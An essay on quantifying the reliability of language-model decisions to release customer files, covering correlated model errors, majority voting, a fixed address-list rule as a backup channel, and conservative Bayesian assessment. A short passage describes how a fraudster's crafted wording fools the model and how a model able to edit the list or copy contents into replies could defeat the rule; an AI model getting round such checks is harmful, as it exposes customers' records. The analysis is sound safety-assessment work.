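The company could design its system so that one model's mistake isn't enough to release a file. Suppose it gives every request to three models, each of which wrongly approves one request in a million, and releases a file only if at least two of them approve. If the models fail independently, a given pair fails on the same request with probability 10⁻¹². There are three pairs, so the system fails on about 3 × 10⁻¹² of requests, or about once in 900 years at a million requests a day. Testing would also be affordable, because showing that a model fails less than once in a million requests takes three million tests without a failure, which would cost about $60,000 per model.

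Software engineers had the same hope long before language models. In *N-version programming*, first proposed in 1978, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the programs vote on each output. Cost was a major obstacle, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have made extra versions cheap and that people are experimenting with the method again.

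### Why testing can't establish independence

With three versions and a majority vote, the system fails when at least two versions fail on the same input:

P(system fails) = P(1 and 2 fail) + P(1 and 3 fail) + P(2 and 3 fail) − 2 · P(all three fail)

The last term corrects for counting triple failures three times. If the versions are independent, each joint probability is the product of the two versions' small failure probabilities, which testers can measure separately. Butler and Finelli pointed out that without independence, the joint probabilities stay in the formula. Every joint failure of two versions is a failure of the system, so each joint probability must be no higher than the system's target failure rate. Measuring a joint probability that low takes as many tests as measuring the system's failure rate directly.

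Moderate amounts of testing can wrongly suggest that versions fail independently. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and independence would imply a system failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. But the versions share a fault that makes them fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years has a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, so the testers might well conclude that the versions are independent. The system's actual failure rate would then be about 300 times higher than they believed.

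Engineers assume that redundant hardware fails independently because they can isolate it physically, for example by putting processors in separate cases with separate power supplies. Programming errors come from human reasoning, and Butler and Finelli knew of no comparable reason to expect different people to make different mistakes. An experiment can detect dependence between failures that is strong enough to appear at moderate failure rates, but no feasible experiment can show that failures are independent at very low rates.

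### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the independence assumption on programs that failed often enough to measure. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other and accepted a version only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all the versions on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

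Most of the programs were very reliable: six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about 126 such inputs. Eight programs failed on two of the inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independent failures at the 99% confidence level.

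Programs from different universities were no more independent than programs from the same one. One version from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on all of those inputs too. If the two had failed independently, they would probably never have failed on the same input.

About half of the faults affected more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds the numbers. Others considered only one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. The programs were short and written by students, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. But inexperience doesn't fully explain the shared mistakes, because the most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several of them.

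The usual explanation is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the joint failure probability of two versions as

P(both fail) = p_A · p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where θ is the difficulty of an input, meaning the chance that a program developed in a given way fails on it. The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one version tend to be hard for the other.

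Suppose one request in 1,000 is hard, and each version fails on one in 1,000 hard requests and on no others. Each version's failure rate is then one in a million. Even if the versions fail independently among the hard requests, two of them fail together with probability 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹. This is a thousand times the rate of 10⁻¹² that would hold if they failed independently across all requests. The majority vote of three fails about 3 × 10⁻⁹ of the time, which is just above the company's target.

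Separate versions still help. Littlewood and Rushby note that the average benefit in Knight and Leveson's later work was considerable, and that Airbus flight control systems have apparently had no critical failures where engineers used diverse software. But Littlewood and Rushby found very little evidence of how large the benefit is on average, let alone for a particular system.

### How often language models share mistakes

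Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, so they may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, especially when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. If this pattern holds as models improve, they will fail less often, but a larger share of their failures will coincide.

When several models answer a multiple-choice question wrongly, they often choose the same wrong answer. On questions about Colombian law, this happened 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them. Models also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation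 of 0.77, while *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much information extra models add. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the effective sample size formula

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

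they were worth about two independent votes. With the same correlation, not even an unlimited number of models would be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independence would predict less than one. When they agreed unanimously, they were right 90.9% of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and people disagreed about many of the items, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings. But a separate test in which models compared replies also gave an effective sample size of about two.

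The company could be stricter and release a file only if every model approves. If three models failed independently, the failure rate would then be 10⁻¹⁸. The actual rate depends on how often all of them are wrong together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured this for 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Some of the 17 may be errors in the answer key, since a wrong key can make every model appear to fail. Chen also found that correlations between pairs of models poorly predicted how often a large group would fail together. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairs predicted that all 67 would fail on only 2.1% of problems.

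For two models with failure rates p₁ and p₂ whose errors have a correlation of ρ, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models have the same low failure rate p and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both fail on the same request is close to p² + ρp. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models with published weights judge whether claims were true, and the correlation between their errors was about 0.25. If the company's models also had a correlation of 0.25 and each failed once in a million requests, a given pair would fail together on one request in four million. The majority vote of three would then make between about 90 and 270 wrongful releases a year. A single model would make 365 a year, and three models with independent errors would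 make one in 900 years.

To meet its target by requiring two models to both approve, the company would need the correlation between their errors to be below about 0.003. It can't assume that the correlation measured for common errors also holds for very rare ones, and it would have to observe joint failures to measure the correlation for rare errors.

Choosing models from different developers helps somewhat. In one of Gorbett and colleagues' comparisons, which used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its activations, the average correlation was 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 between families. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only slightly, from 9.8% to 8.9%, because it depended about as much on the models' individual error rates as on the correlation. When failures are very rare, the correlation matters more, and the same drop in correlation would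 reduce joint failures by about 28%.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models each accept both claims, both have accepted a false one. Counting these cases gives a lower limit on the rate of shared errors, so the company could use this method to show that its models fail together too often. It couldn't use the method to show that they rarely do, because two models that both accept the false claim and reject the true one can't be told apart from two models that are right.

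### Asking one model several times

The company could also send each request to the same model several times and use the majority answer. Whether this helps depends on the request's elicitation probability. The table shows how often the majority is wrong if the answers to the same request are independent.

| Chance that one answer is wrong | Majority of 3 wrong | Majority of 11 wrong |
|---|---|---|
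| 1% | 0.03% | 0.00000004% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 7.8% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 75.3% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.97% |

Majority voting almost eliminates occasional slips, but it makes failures more likely on any request that the model gets wrong more than half the time. If the model consistently accepts a certain forged letter as genuine, asking it eleven times won't prevent the mistake.

Suppose the company's model fails once in a million requests. Half of these failures are slips on requests where it errs 1% of the time, and the other half are on requests where it always errs. Eleven votes remove practically all the slips, but this only halves the failure rate, and adding more votes doesn't lower it further.

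### A million steps without an error

Voting has worked well on a task where nearly all the errors were slips. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., November 2025) describes how language models solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model with an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of a mistake on each move would have essentially no chance of finishing without an error.

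The researchers gave each move to a fresh call of the model, with only the information needed for that move. They discarded answers that were too long or had the wrong format, and continued sampling until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. If each vote is wrong with probability q, and all the wrong votes go to the same answer, the chance that the wrong answer wins by k votes is

1 / (1 + ((1 − q)/q)^k)

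For q = 0.2% and k = 3, this is about 8 × 10⁻⁹ per move, or a 0.8% chance of any error in the whole puzzle. A few extra votes per move make a modest model very reliable, as long as there is no position on which it is usually wrong.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The researchers' instructions included a short rule that determines every move, so the model had to follow a strategy rather than invent one. A few numbers describe the position completely, so the model can choose each move in a fresh call without a record of earlier ones. Each move has one right answer in a fixed format, so a program can count the votes. Also, nobody was choosing positions to confuse the model.

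The company could also break its decision into steps, such as reading the name, finding the account and comparing the dates. This would reduce slips in each step. But judging whether a letter is genuine would still be a single hard step, and no rule in the instructions settles it.

Even this success is limited evidence of a very low failure rate. If the moves count as independent tests, 1,048,575 of them without an error give a 95% upper bound on the error rate of 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ per move by the rule of three, about 1,000 times the company's target. The much lower figure of 8 × 10⁻⁹ depends on assuming that the votes are independent and that every position is about equally easy.

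### A second channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby proposed a way to avoid the independence problem. In the early 1990s, Littlewood had helped assess the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which has two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that it had no faults. The backup is hard-wired and so much simpler that an engineer might reasonably claim its design has no faults.

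They call the complex system channel A and the simple one channel B. Channel B is *perfect* if it never fails in a way that matters for safety, however long it runs. Nobody can be certain that it is perfect, so the assessor gives a probability p_B that it is not. Let p_A be the probability that channel A fails on a randomly selected demand. The system fails only if both channels fail, and a perfect channel never fails, so

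P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)

= P(A fails | B is imperfect) · P(B is imperfect)

= p_A · p_B

The last step needs a kind of independence that is much easier to justify. Whether channel B has a fault depends on its design and doesn't change from one demand to the next. If p_A is already known, learning that B has a fault somewhere doesn't change the probability that A will fail on the next demand. But if both channels fail occasionally, a failure of one suggests that the current demand is hard, so the other is more likely to fail too.

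The bound is also cautious because it assumes that an imperfect channel B fails every time A does. A real fault in B would probably affect only some of those demands. Burns and Littlewood's *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* derives the same bound for failure rates per hour.

### A fixed rule for releasing records

The company could apply this by keeping a list of the addresses where each customer has agreed to have files sent. The model (channel A) still decides whether to approve a request. Before any file leaves, a short conventional program (channel B) looks up the address and blocks the release if it isn't on the list.

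For releases to unlisted addresses, the model's failure rate times the chance that the rule is imperfect must not exceed 2.7 × 10⁻⁹. Littlewood and Rushby consider a chance of imperfection from one in 100 to one in 10,000 credible for a simple channel that engineers have thoroughly verified.

| Chance that the rule is imperfect | Failure rate allowed for the model | Tests without a failure, 95% | Model charges |
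|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 11 million | $220,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 million | $22,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 110,000 | $2,200 |

In the middle row, the company needs 1.1 million tests instead of 1.1 billion. But this result averages two very different possibilities. There is a 99.9% chance that no file ever goes to an unlisted address, and a 0.1% chance that the rule has a fault and up to 1,000 files a year go to one.

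The probability that the rule is imperfect can't be zero, even with a mathematical proof. Burns and Littlewood mention a timing analysis for a car communications system that researchers "proved" correct in 1994. Manufacturers used the analysis for at least 20 million cars before someone found a flaw in it in 2007.

The two channels may also share a problem, such as a misunderstanding of what the system is supposed to do. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by adding a probability C that both channels are certain to fail:

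P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) · P_A · P_B

Here P_A and P_B are the assessor's estimates of the two probabilities when there is no such shared problem. In their example, C is 10⁻⁵, P_A is 10⁻³ and P_B is 10⁻², which gives a bound of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. If P_B were ten times lower, as in the example in *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, the bound would fall only to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, because C would then make up most of it. A C of 10⁻⁵ is about 3,700 times the company's target. Littlewood and Rushby suggest this may be a reason to distrust claims of ultra-high reliability, or a sign that their treatment of shared problems is too crude.

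### What the rule leaves out

A fixed rule can check only what its designers can specify exactly, such as whether an address is on the list. It cannot check whether the person asking is the customer. If a fraudster has access to a listed email account, the address passes the check and only the model can prevent the release.

Suppose the model wrongly approves 2.7 requests in a million, and one in twenty of these wrongful approvals sends the file to a listed address. The rule can't stop those releases, about 49 a year. To show that the total stays below one a year, the company would still need more than a billion tests of the failures that the rule doesn't cover. The rule makes the whole problem easier only if the company changes its service so that nearly every wrongful release breaks the rule, for example by sending files only to an address that the customer has confirmed in person.

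The model also must not be able to change the list. If it can add an address after reading a letter of authority, a forged letter defeats both channels at once. And the rule must cover every way the model can send the file's contents. A program that checks only attachments won't stop the model from copying the contents into its reply.

A strict rule causes false alarms. If one request in 10,000 comes with a new letter of authority, the rule blocks about 100 legitimate requests a day, and people have to review them. At $10 per review, that costs $365,000 a year. Letting the model override the rule in urgent cases would remove the protection.

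Littlewood and Rushby describe two aircraft incidents that illustrate these problems. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed, probably to prevent false alarms. In 1997, a monitor on an Airbus A300 treated very fast rolling as a sign of faulty data and triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' displays. The aircraft was stalling and really was rolling that fast. The monitor worked as designed, but its designers had chosen the wrong condition for it to check.

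The bound p_A · p_B applies to randomly selected requests, but attackers choose theirs. A fraudster who finds a wording that always fools the model raises p_A to one, and may also look for requests on which the rule fails. The bound is then p_B, and the tests of the model no longer help. A p_B of one in 1,000 is the chance that the rule has a fault, not the share of attacks that succeed. Most likely the rule is perfect and no attack on it ever works, but if it has a fault, an attacker who finds it can use it again and again. Adding the rule is still much better than relying on the model alone, because engineers can examine a short program completely.

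### Why a second language model can't replace the rule

The company might prefer a second language model as channel B, since it could judge letters and identities as well as addresses. But a model normally samples each token from a probability distribution that gives every token some chance, so its chance of wrongly approving a request is never exactly zero, and over enough requests it will eventually do so. Such a model is certainly imperfect, so p_B is one and the bound is no lower than p_A.

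The second model may still catch many of the first one's mistakes. But to calculate how many, the company would have to measure how often the two models fail together, which Littlewood and Rushby's method was meant to avoid.

Switching off the randomness doesn't solve this. A model that always chose the most likely token might never fail, but nobody has a practical way to verify that for every possible text, and even at that setting a service may give different answers to identical requests. The company could also block certain tokens from the output. The program enforcing the restriction would provide that guarantee, so the program would be the channel that may be perfect. A language model can help to write such a program, as long as engineers verify the finished code before use and it doesn't change afterwards.

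### Proving part and testing the rest

Verification and testing can also be combined within one program. In September 2026, Ray and Thakkar presented a method that divides a program's possible inputs into regions. If an automated solver can prove that the program behaves correctly throughout a region, that region needs no tests. The method tests the remaining regions with random inputs and combines the results into a single interval for the failure rate.

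In their illustration, one call to the solver proves that a safety monitor always gives the right answer for inputs below 50, which make up 99.43% of real use. The solver can't resolve a condition in the rest of the code, so the method draws its tests only from inputs of 50 or more. Each of those tests is worth about 176 drawn from all inputs.

If the unproved inputs make up a share w of real use and the program fails on a fraction p_R of them, the overall failure rate is w · p_R. For a target τ, the number of tests without a failure falls from 3/τ to

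n ≈ 3w / τ

With a target failure rate of one in a billion, proving correct behavior for all but a thousandth of real use reduces the number of tests needed from three billion to three million, and proving it for all but a millionth reduces the number to 3,000. If the unproven fraction is below the target, no tests are needed.

These figures come from the formula, and Ray and Thakkar's experiments had less demanding targets. On 126 benchmark programs, their tool determined the failure rate exactly for 59, compared with 51 for a method that relied only on proof. Ordinary random testing gave a better result than the tool on 62 programs. Its typical interval was also narrower. Ray and Thakkar attributed this to its interval formula, which gives narrow intervals when the measured rate is close to zero.

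The tool requires a deterministic program with a finite set of whole-number inputs and a known operational profile. A language model that reads free text meets none of these conditions in practice. But the company could prove properties of the ordinary code around the model. For instance, a conventional program could handle all routine requests and pass only one request in 1,000 to the model. If engineers proved that this program never wrongly releases a file itself, the company would need 1.1 million failure-free tests of the requests that reach the model instead of 1.1 billion.

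Unlike importance sampling, this gives a reason to believe that failures can occur only on certain requests. The saving still depends on how many requests reach the model. If customers send ten times as many unusual requests, the company needs ten times as many tests. A fraudster can ensure that every request reaches the model, so for attacks w is one and there is no saving.

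## Adding evidence that does not come from tests

A strong enough prior belief can make up for missing tests. In a 1993 example from Littlewood and Strigini, an engineer could accept even odds of a million hours without failure after 1,000 hours of testing only if the engineer's odds were already close to even before the tests.

The company is in the same position. It might run a million tests without a failure. If the model's failure rate were exactly at the target, the chance of such a run would be 99.7%. If the rate were ten times higher, the chance would still be 97.3%. The run therefore hardly helps to distinguish the two cases, and the company would have to rely mostly on other evidence. That evidence could come from how developers built the model, mathematical proof, an inspection of the model's internals or its record in use.

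### The record of a development method

Suppose developers have used the same method for several products, and every one of them met its reliability requirement. Littlewood and Strigini asked how far this record justifies trust in the next product. They treated each product as an independent trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumed an observer with no initial idea of that chance. After n successes in n trials, the observer should expect the next product to succeed with probability

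(n + 1) / (n + 2)

Ten successes give 92%, and a hundred give 99%. Developers would need about a billion successful products to reduce the remaining doubt to one in a billion.

For the company, a success would be a model shown to meet its target. Makers replace their models too quickly for ordinary use to confirm even one success, so the company would probably have to start from n = 0, where the formula gives one half. That figure reflects a lack of evidence and doesn't mean that half of all models would meet the target.

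Littlewood and Strigini thought even this calculation was probably too optimistic, because a new product may differ from the earlier ones in some important way. They asked whether automatic landing software is similar to software that moves an aircraft's control surfaces, and knew of no convincing way to measure such similarity. It is just as unclear how much one language model's record shows about a successor trained on different data.

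### When doubt counts as failure

Safety assessors sometimes collect evidence for a strong claim and then treat a much weaker claim as certain. An expert might be 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 100,000 demands, and conclude that a failure rate of one in 1,000 is safe to assume. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) shows when this reasoning is valid.

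Let y be the failure rate in the strong claim and x the expert's doubt, the probability that the true rate is higher than y. If the expert says nothing more, the most pessimistic belief compatible with the statement is that the system fails at rate y if the claim is true and on every demand if it is false. The probability that the next demand fails is then at most

(1 − x) · y + x · 1 = x + y − xy

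In the example, x is 0.01 and y is 0.00001, so the result is just over one in 100. This is ten times worse than the supposedly safe figure of one in 1,000, and nearly all of the result comes from the doubt. An expert who wants to claim one in 1,000 based on a belief in one in 10,000 must be 99.91% confident in that belief.

For the company, x and y together must not exceed 2.7 × 10⁻⁹. If it divides this allowance equally, it must believe that the failure rate is below 1.4 × 10⁻⁹, with less than a 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ chance of being wrong. No expert could justify such confidence, because that chance has to include every possible mistake in the argument, such as a fault in the grading program or a kind of request that nobody thought of.

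### Combining partial belief with clean tests

The bound is weak because it assumes that if the claim is wrong, the system always fails, which a few tests would reveal. Bishop and colleagues therefore calculated the bound after n demands without a failure. The most pessimistic belief still assigns probability 1 − x to the failure rate y, but now assigns probability x to some higher rate z. If z were very high, the system would almost certainly have failed during the tests, and if z were close to y, it would add little to the expected failure rate. The calculation uses the z that makes the expected failure rate as high as possible.

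In one case, an expert is 99% confident that the failure rate is below 0.0005. Before any tests, the expert can safely use a failure probability of 0.010495. After only 50 demands without a failure, this figure falls to 0.000573, close to the expert's original bound of 0.0005.

When x is small, the worst-case result is approximately y + x/(2.7n). The next table shows the full calculation for the company, with y set to half the target. The first row is for an observer who considers all failure rates equally likely.

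| Confidence beforehand that the rate is below half the target | Clean tests until the expected rate meets the target |
|---|---|
| No prior belief | 365 million |
| 50% | 200 million |
| 90% | 29 million |
| 99% | 2.7 million |
| 99.9% | 270,000 |

If the company were 99% confident before testing, it would need 2.7 million tests, which would cost about $54,000. But by the rule of three, that many tests without a failure support an upper bound on the failure rate of only 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, about 400 times the target. The company would have to rely on its prior belief to conclude that the rate is as low as the target.

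More tests can't bring the worst-case figure below y unless the expert also gives some probability to the system being perfect. With that probability, a long enough run of tests without a failure brings the figure as close to zero as desired. This doesn't help with a language model that samples its answers, because such a model can't be perfect. *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, 2016) also covers "quasi-perfection", a failure rate that is tiny but not zero. One set of examples uses a limit of 10⁻⁷, 37 times the company's target.

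In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only beliefs they can defend, because a complete prior distribution would often add assumptions that nobody can justify. The calculation then finds the worst result among all the prior distributions that fit those beliefs. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) gives 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 as an example of such a partial belief.

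Which prior is the worst depends on what the assessor wants to claim, as *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) points out. The previous table concerns the expected failure rate. If the company instead wants to be 95% confident that the rate is below the target τ, the worst prior places all the doubt just above τ, where tests have the most trouble detecting it. With prior confidence θ that the rate is at most y, the odds in favour of the claim after n clean tests are

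θ / (1 − θ) · e^(n(τ − y))

and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. Suppose the company's prior belief is that the rate is below a tenth of the target.

| Confidence beforehand | Clean tests for 95% confidence in the target |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 billion |
| 80% | 630 million |
| 90% | 300 million |
| 94% | 78 million |
| 94.9% | 8.5 million |

The company can rely on little testing only if it is almost 95% confident before it starts. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise finds that fairly high prior confidence could reduce the number of failure-free miles a driverless car must drive to a feasible level.

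### A method for language models

In November 2025, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues adapted this approach to language models. Their method sorts tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and divides each domain into narrower types. An assessor supplies three inputs:

- the number of tasks of each type that the model attempted and got right
- the share of each type in real use
- a range of prior beliefs for each domain.

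For example, an assessor might believe that a model succeeds on 80% to 90% of reasoning tasks, with about as much confidence as they would have after observing it on 30 to 100 tasks.

The method uses results on one type of task to inform the estimates for other types in the same domain, so the estimate for a type with few tests also draws on results from the other types. It treats different domains as independent. It then repeats the calculation for many of the prior beliefs in the assessor's range. The output is a band of probability distributions for the success rate and the chance that the model will complete the next n tasks without a failure.

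The method assumes that tasks are independent and run in fresh sessions, that the shares of real use are known, and that each task has a yes-or-no result.

The researchers tried it on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5, with two sets of programming problems and two of reading questions. The expected chance of success on the next task was between 80% and 87%. At 87%, a model has about a 25% chance of completing ten tasks in a row.

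The mix of tasks could matter more than the choice of model. GPT-4o answered 90.9% of the easier set of reading questions correctly but only 55.2% of the harder set. If the harder questions rose from 10% to 90% of use, its success rate on reading would fall from about 87% to 59%. The same change would lower Sonnet 4.5's rate only from about 89% to 85%.

In a simulation with 1,900 tasks and a true success rate of 58.6%, the method's central estimates ranged from 57.4% to 58.2%, and its 90% interval ran from 54.5% to 61.0%. The published figures for ten times as many tasks are harder to interpret because, in two of the three cases, the central estimates lie below the lower end of the 90% interval, which is impossible if the figures were calculated correctly.

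With this method, the assessor states prior beliefs explicitly and can see how much the answer depends on them, but still has to justify them. A few thousand test results outweigh the prior when a model fails on one task in six, but would leave it almost unchanged at the company's target.

### What could justify a strong belief about a model

Engineers can build trust in an ordinary product by making small changes to a proven design, replacing one weak part, testing the new part and leaving the rest alone. Littlewood and Strigini warned that this works less well for software, where a repair can introduce a new fault. In some large systems, repairs eventually become as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. The approach suits language models even less, because further training can change weights throughout the model. A careful training process gives reason to expect fewer failures,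 but without a long record of confirmed successes it doesn't support a figure near the company's target.

Formal proof could in principle support a much stronger belief, but Littlewood and Strigini pointed out two problems with it in 1993. The proof may contain an error, in which case the true failure rate could be anything from very low to very high. The proof also applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match reality. Both doubts belong in x. The company can use proof to support a figure for the ordinary code around the model, such as the address rule, but not for the model's judgement of letters, because nobody can formally specify which letters are genuine.

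Proof tools have improved since 1993. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) describes a trial in which researchers planted 48 errors in designs for car software. Human reviewers and two automated tools each found all 48. The tool based on formal methods, made by Tudor's company, was 60% to 80% faster and found a 49th error that nobody had planted. This is good evidence that the tool is useful, but a tool that finds 48 errors out of 48 might still miss up to 6% of such errors, at 95% confidence.

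The same arithmetic applies to inspecting a model's internals. Littlewood and Ladkin wrote that assessors of conventional software usually need to know its internal design, but that this knowledge is rarely if ever sufficient by itself. Suppose researchers had a method for examining a language model's weights and activations for faults that cause wrongful releases, and it also found all 48 planted faults. If the company initially thought there was a 10% chance that its model had such a fault, and the method misses 6% of faults, an inspection that found nothing would lower that chance to about 0.7%.

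That would be a valuable result, but the doubt would still be several million times too large for the bound x + y − xy. Reducing the doubt from 10% to 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ would require an inspection that misses no more than about one fault in 80 million. Showing that an inspection is this sensitive would take about 240 million planted faults that resemble the real ones. Inspection is more useful for finding a particular fault or giving testers a reason to concentrate on certain requests.

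### Gradual release and driverless cars

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show at 95% confidence that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so by the rule of three the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance.

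RAND's calculation used no prior belief, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reworked the problem with conservative Bayesian inference. In 2025, Waymo's researchers reported on 56.7 million miles without a human driver, about a fifth of RAND's figure. They found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than expected from human drivers over the same distance. Such crashes are much more common than deaths, so the fleet could provide evidence about them sooner than about deaths.

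*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes *confidence bootstrapping*, a method for gradually releasing a system whose reliability is uncertain. At each stage, assessors use conservative Bayesian inference to calculate a lower limit on the probability that the system will run for a limited future period without failing. They keep exposure low at first, and each safe period supports a stronger prediction for the next.

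The company could use the model in similar stages. Suppose clerks check the model's first 10,000 decisions and find no failures. In each later stage, the model handles as many requests as it has already handled without a failure. The formula by Bishop and colleagues then gives an upper limit on the number of wrongful releases the company should expect per stage because of its doubt about the prior belief.

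| Doubt about the prior belief | Expected wrongful releases per stage, at most |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004 |
| 10% | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.28 |
| No prior belief | about 1 |

The first three rows leave out the failures that would occur even if the prior belief were correct. These are very few in the early stages. After 16 stages, the model would have handled about 650 million requests. A doubt of 1% would add at most 0.06 expected wrongful releases over the whole period. Gradual release therefore limits the harm while evidence accumulates, but it doesn't reduce the number of clean requests that a 95% upper bound requires.

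The comparison with cars is limited because a wrongly released file is harder to notice than a serious crash. The company may discover the error months later or never. If it learns of only one wrongful release in ten, it will overestimate the system's reliability at every stage.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* also reports on methods that carry evidence from an old version of a car's software to a new one, if assessors have reason to believe the change was an improvement. But a retrained language model may be better on average and still fail on requests that its predecessor handled correctly.

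### The dispute over failure probabilities

Some engineers think nobody should assign failure probabilities to software at all. Daniels and Tudor call the standard models "fundamentally flawed" because they assume a program has the same chance of success every time it runs. They imagine a program with a counter that works 65,535 times and fails on the next run. Another of their programs can't handle 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without failing and break down the next day. They also doubt that running a million copies for an hour shows how one copy will behave over a million hours.

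Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replied that these examples don't meet the model's requirement of independent trials that each start in a known state. The counter violates this requirement unless engineers reset it. In the other example, the date is one of the program's inputs, and testing over four years without a leap day leaves out the date that causes the failure. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *Letter to the Editor*, called that omission a textbook mistake and saw no reason to give up statistical evidence because of it.

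Both sides agree that tests can't show a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours before a system enters service. Daniels and Tudor would rely on formal methods and on the aviation industry's guidance for software development. They point out that more than 27,000 commercial jets were in service, and that investigators had not blamed the loss of any passenger aircraft on software that was developed under this guidance but failed to meet its requirements. In the accidents where software did contribute, such as those of the Boeing 737 MAX, the software met its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe.

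Littlewood and Strigini found the aviation record impressive, but noted that an appeal to 30 years of experience is itself a statistical argument. To support it, Daniels and Tudor would have to show that most of the systems met the target and that the guidance was the reason. They could then estimate the chance that the next aircraft will meet it too. This is a strong reply, because the record is evidence only if someone has counted the successes and failures. Daniels and Tudor's examples are still a useful warning for testing language models, since it is easy to overlook an input such as the date or the contents of a model's memory.

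Leaving out the software's failure rate can also lead to bad decisions. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, considers a system that fails if part C fails, or if the software and its mechanical backup both fail. The backup has a failure rate of 10⁻² and part C has one of 10⁻⁵. Engineers sometimes give the software an implausibly low rate, such as 10⁻³¹, and then part C appears to be the only part worth improving. If they can justify only 10⁻² for the software, the software and its backup fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁴, assuming independence. That is ten times the rate for part C, so improvements should start with the software and its backup. An estimate within a factor of ten would be enough to choose correctly.

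The company could make the same mistake. If it assumed that its model never releases a file wrongly, it might spend its whole security budget on protecting against stolen passwords.

### Choosing a target that tests can reach

When evidence for a reliability target is missing, sometimes the best answer is to lower the target. The main protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. According to Bishop and colleagues, experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the simpler backup system could support a stronger claim. Regulators licensed the reactor on that basis, and extensive testing later confirmed the figure with high confidence.

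A new system may also replace people who make mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of surgery, where surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. The robot might also perform operations that no human surgeon could.

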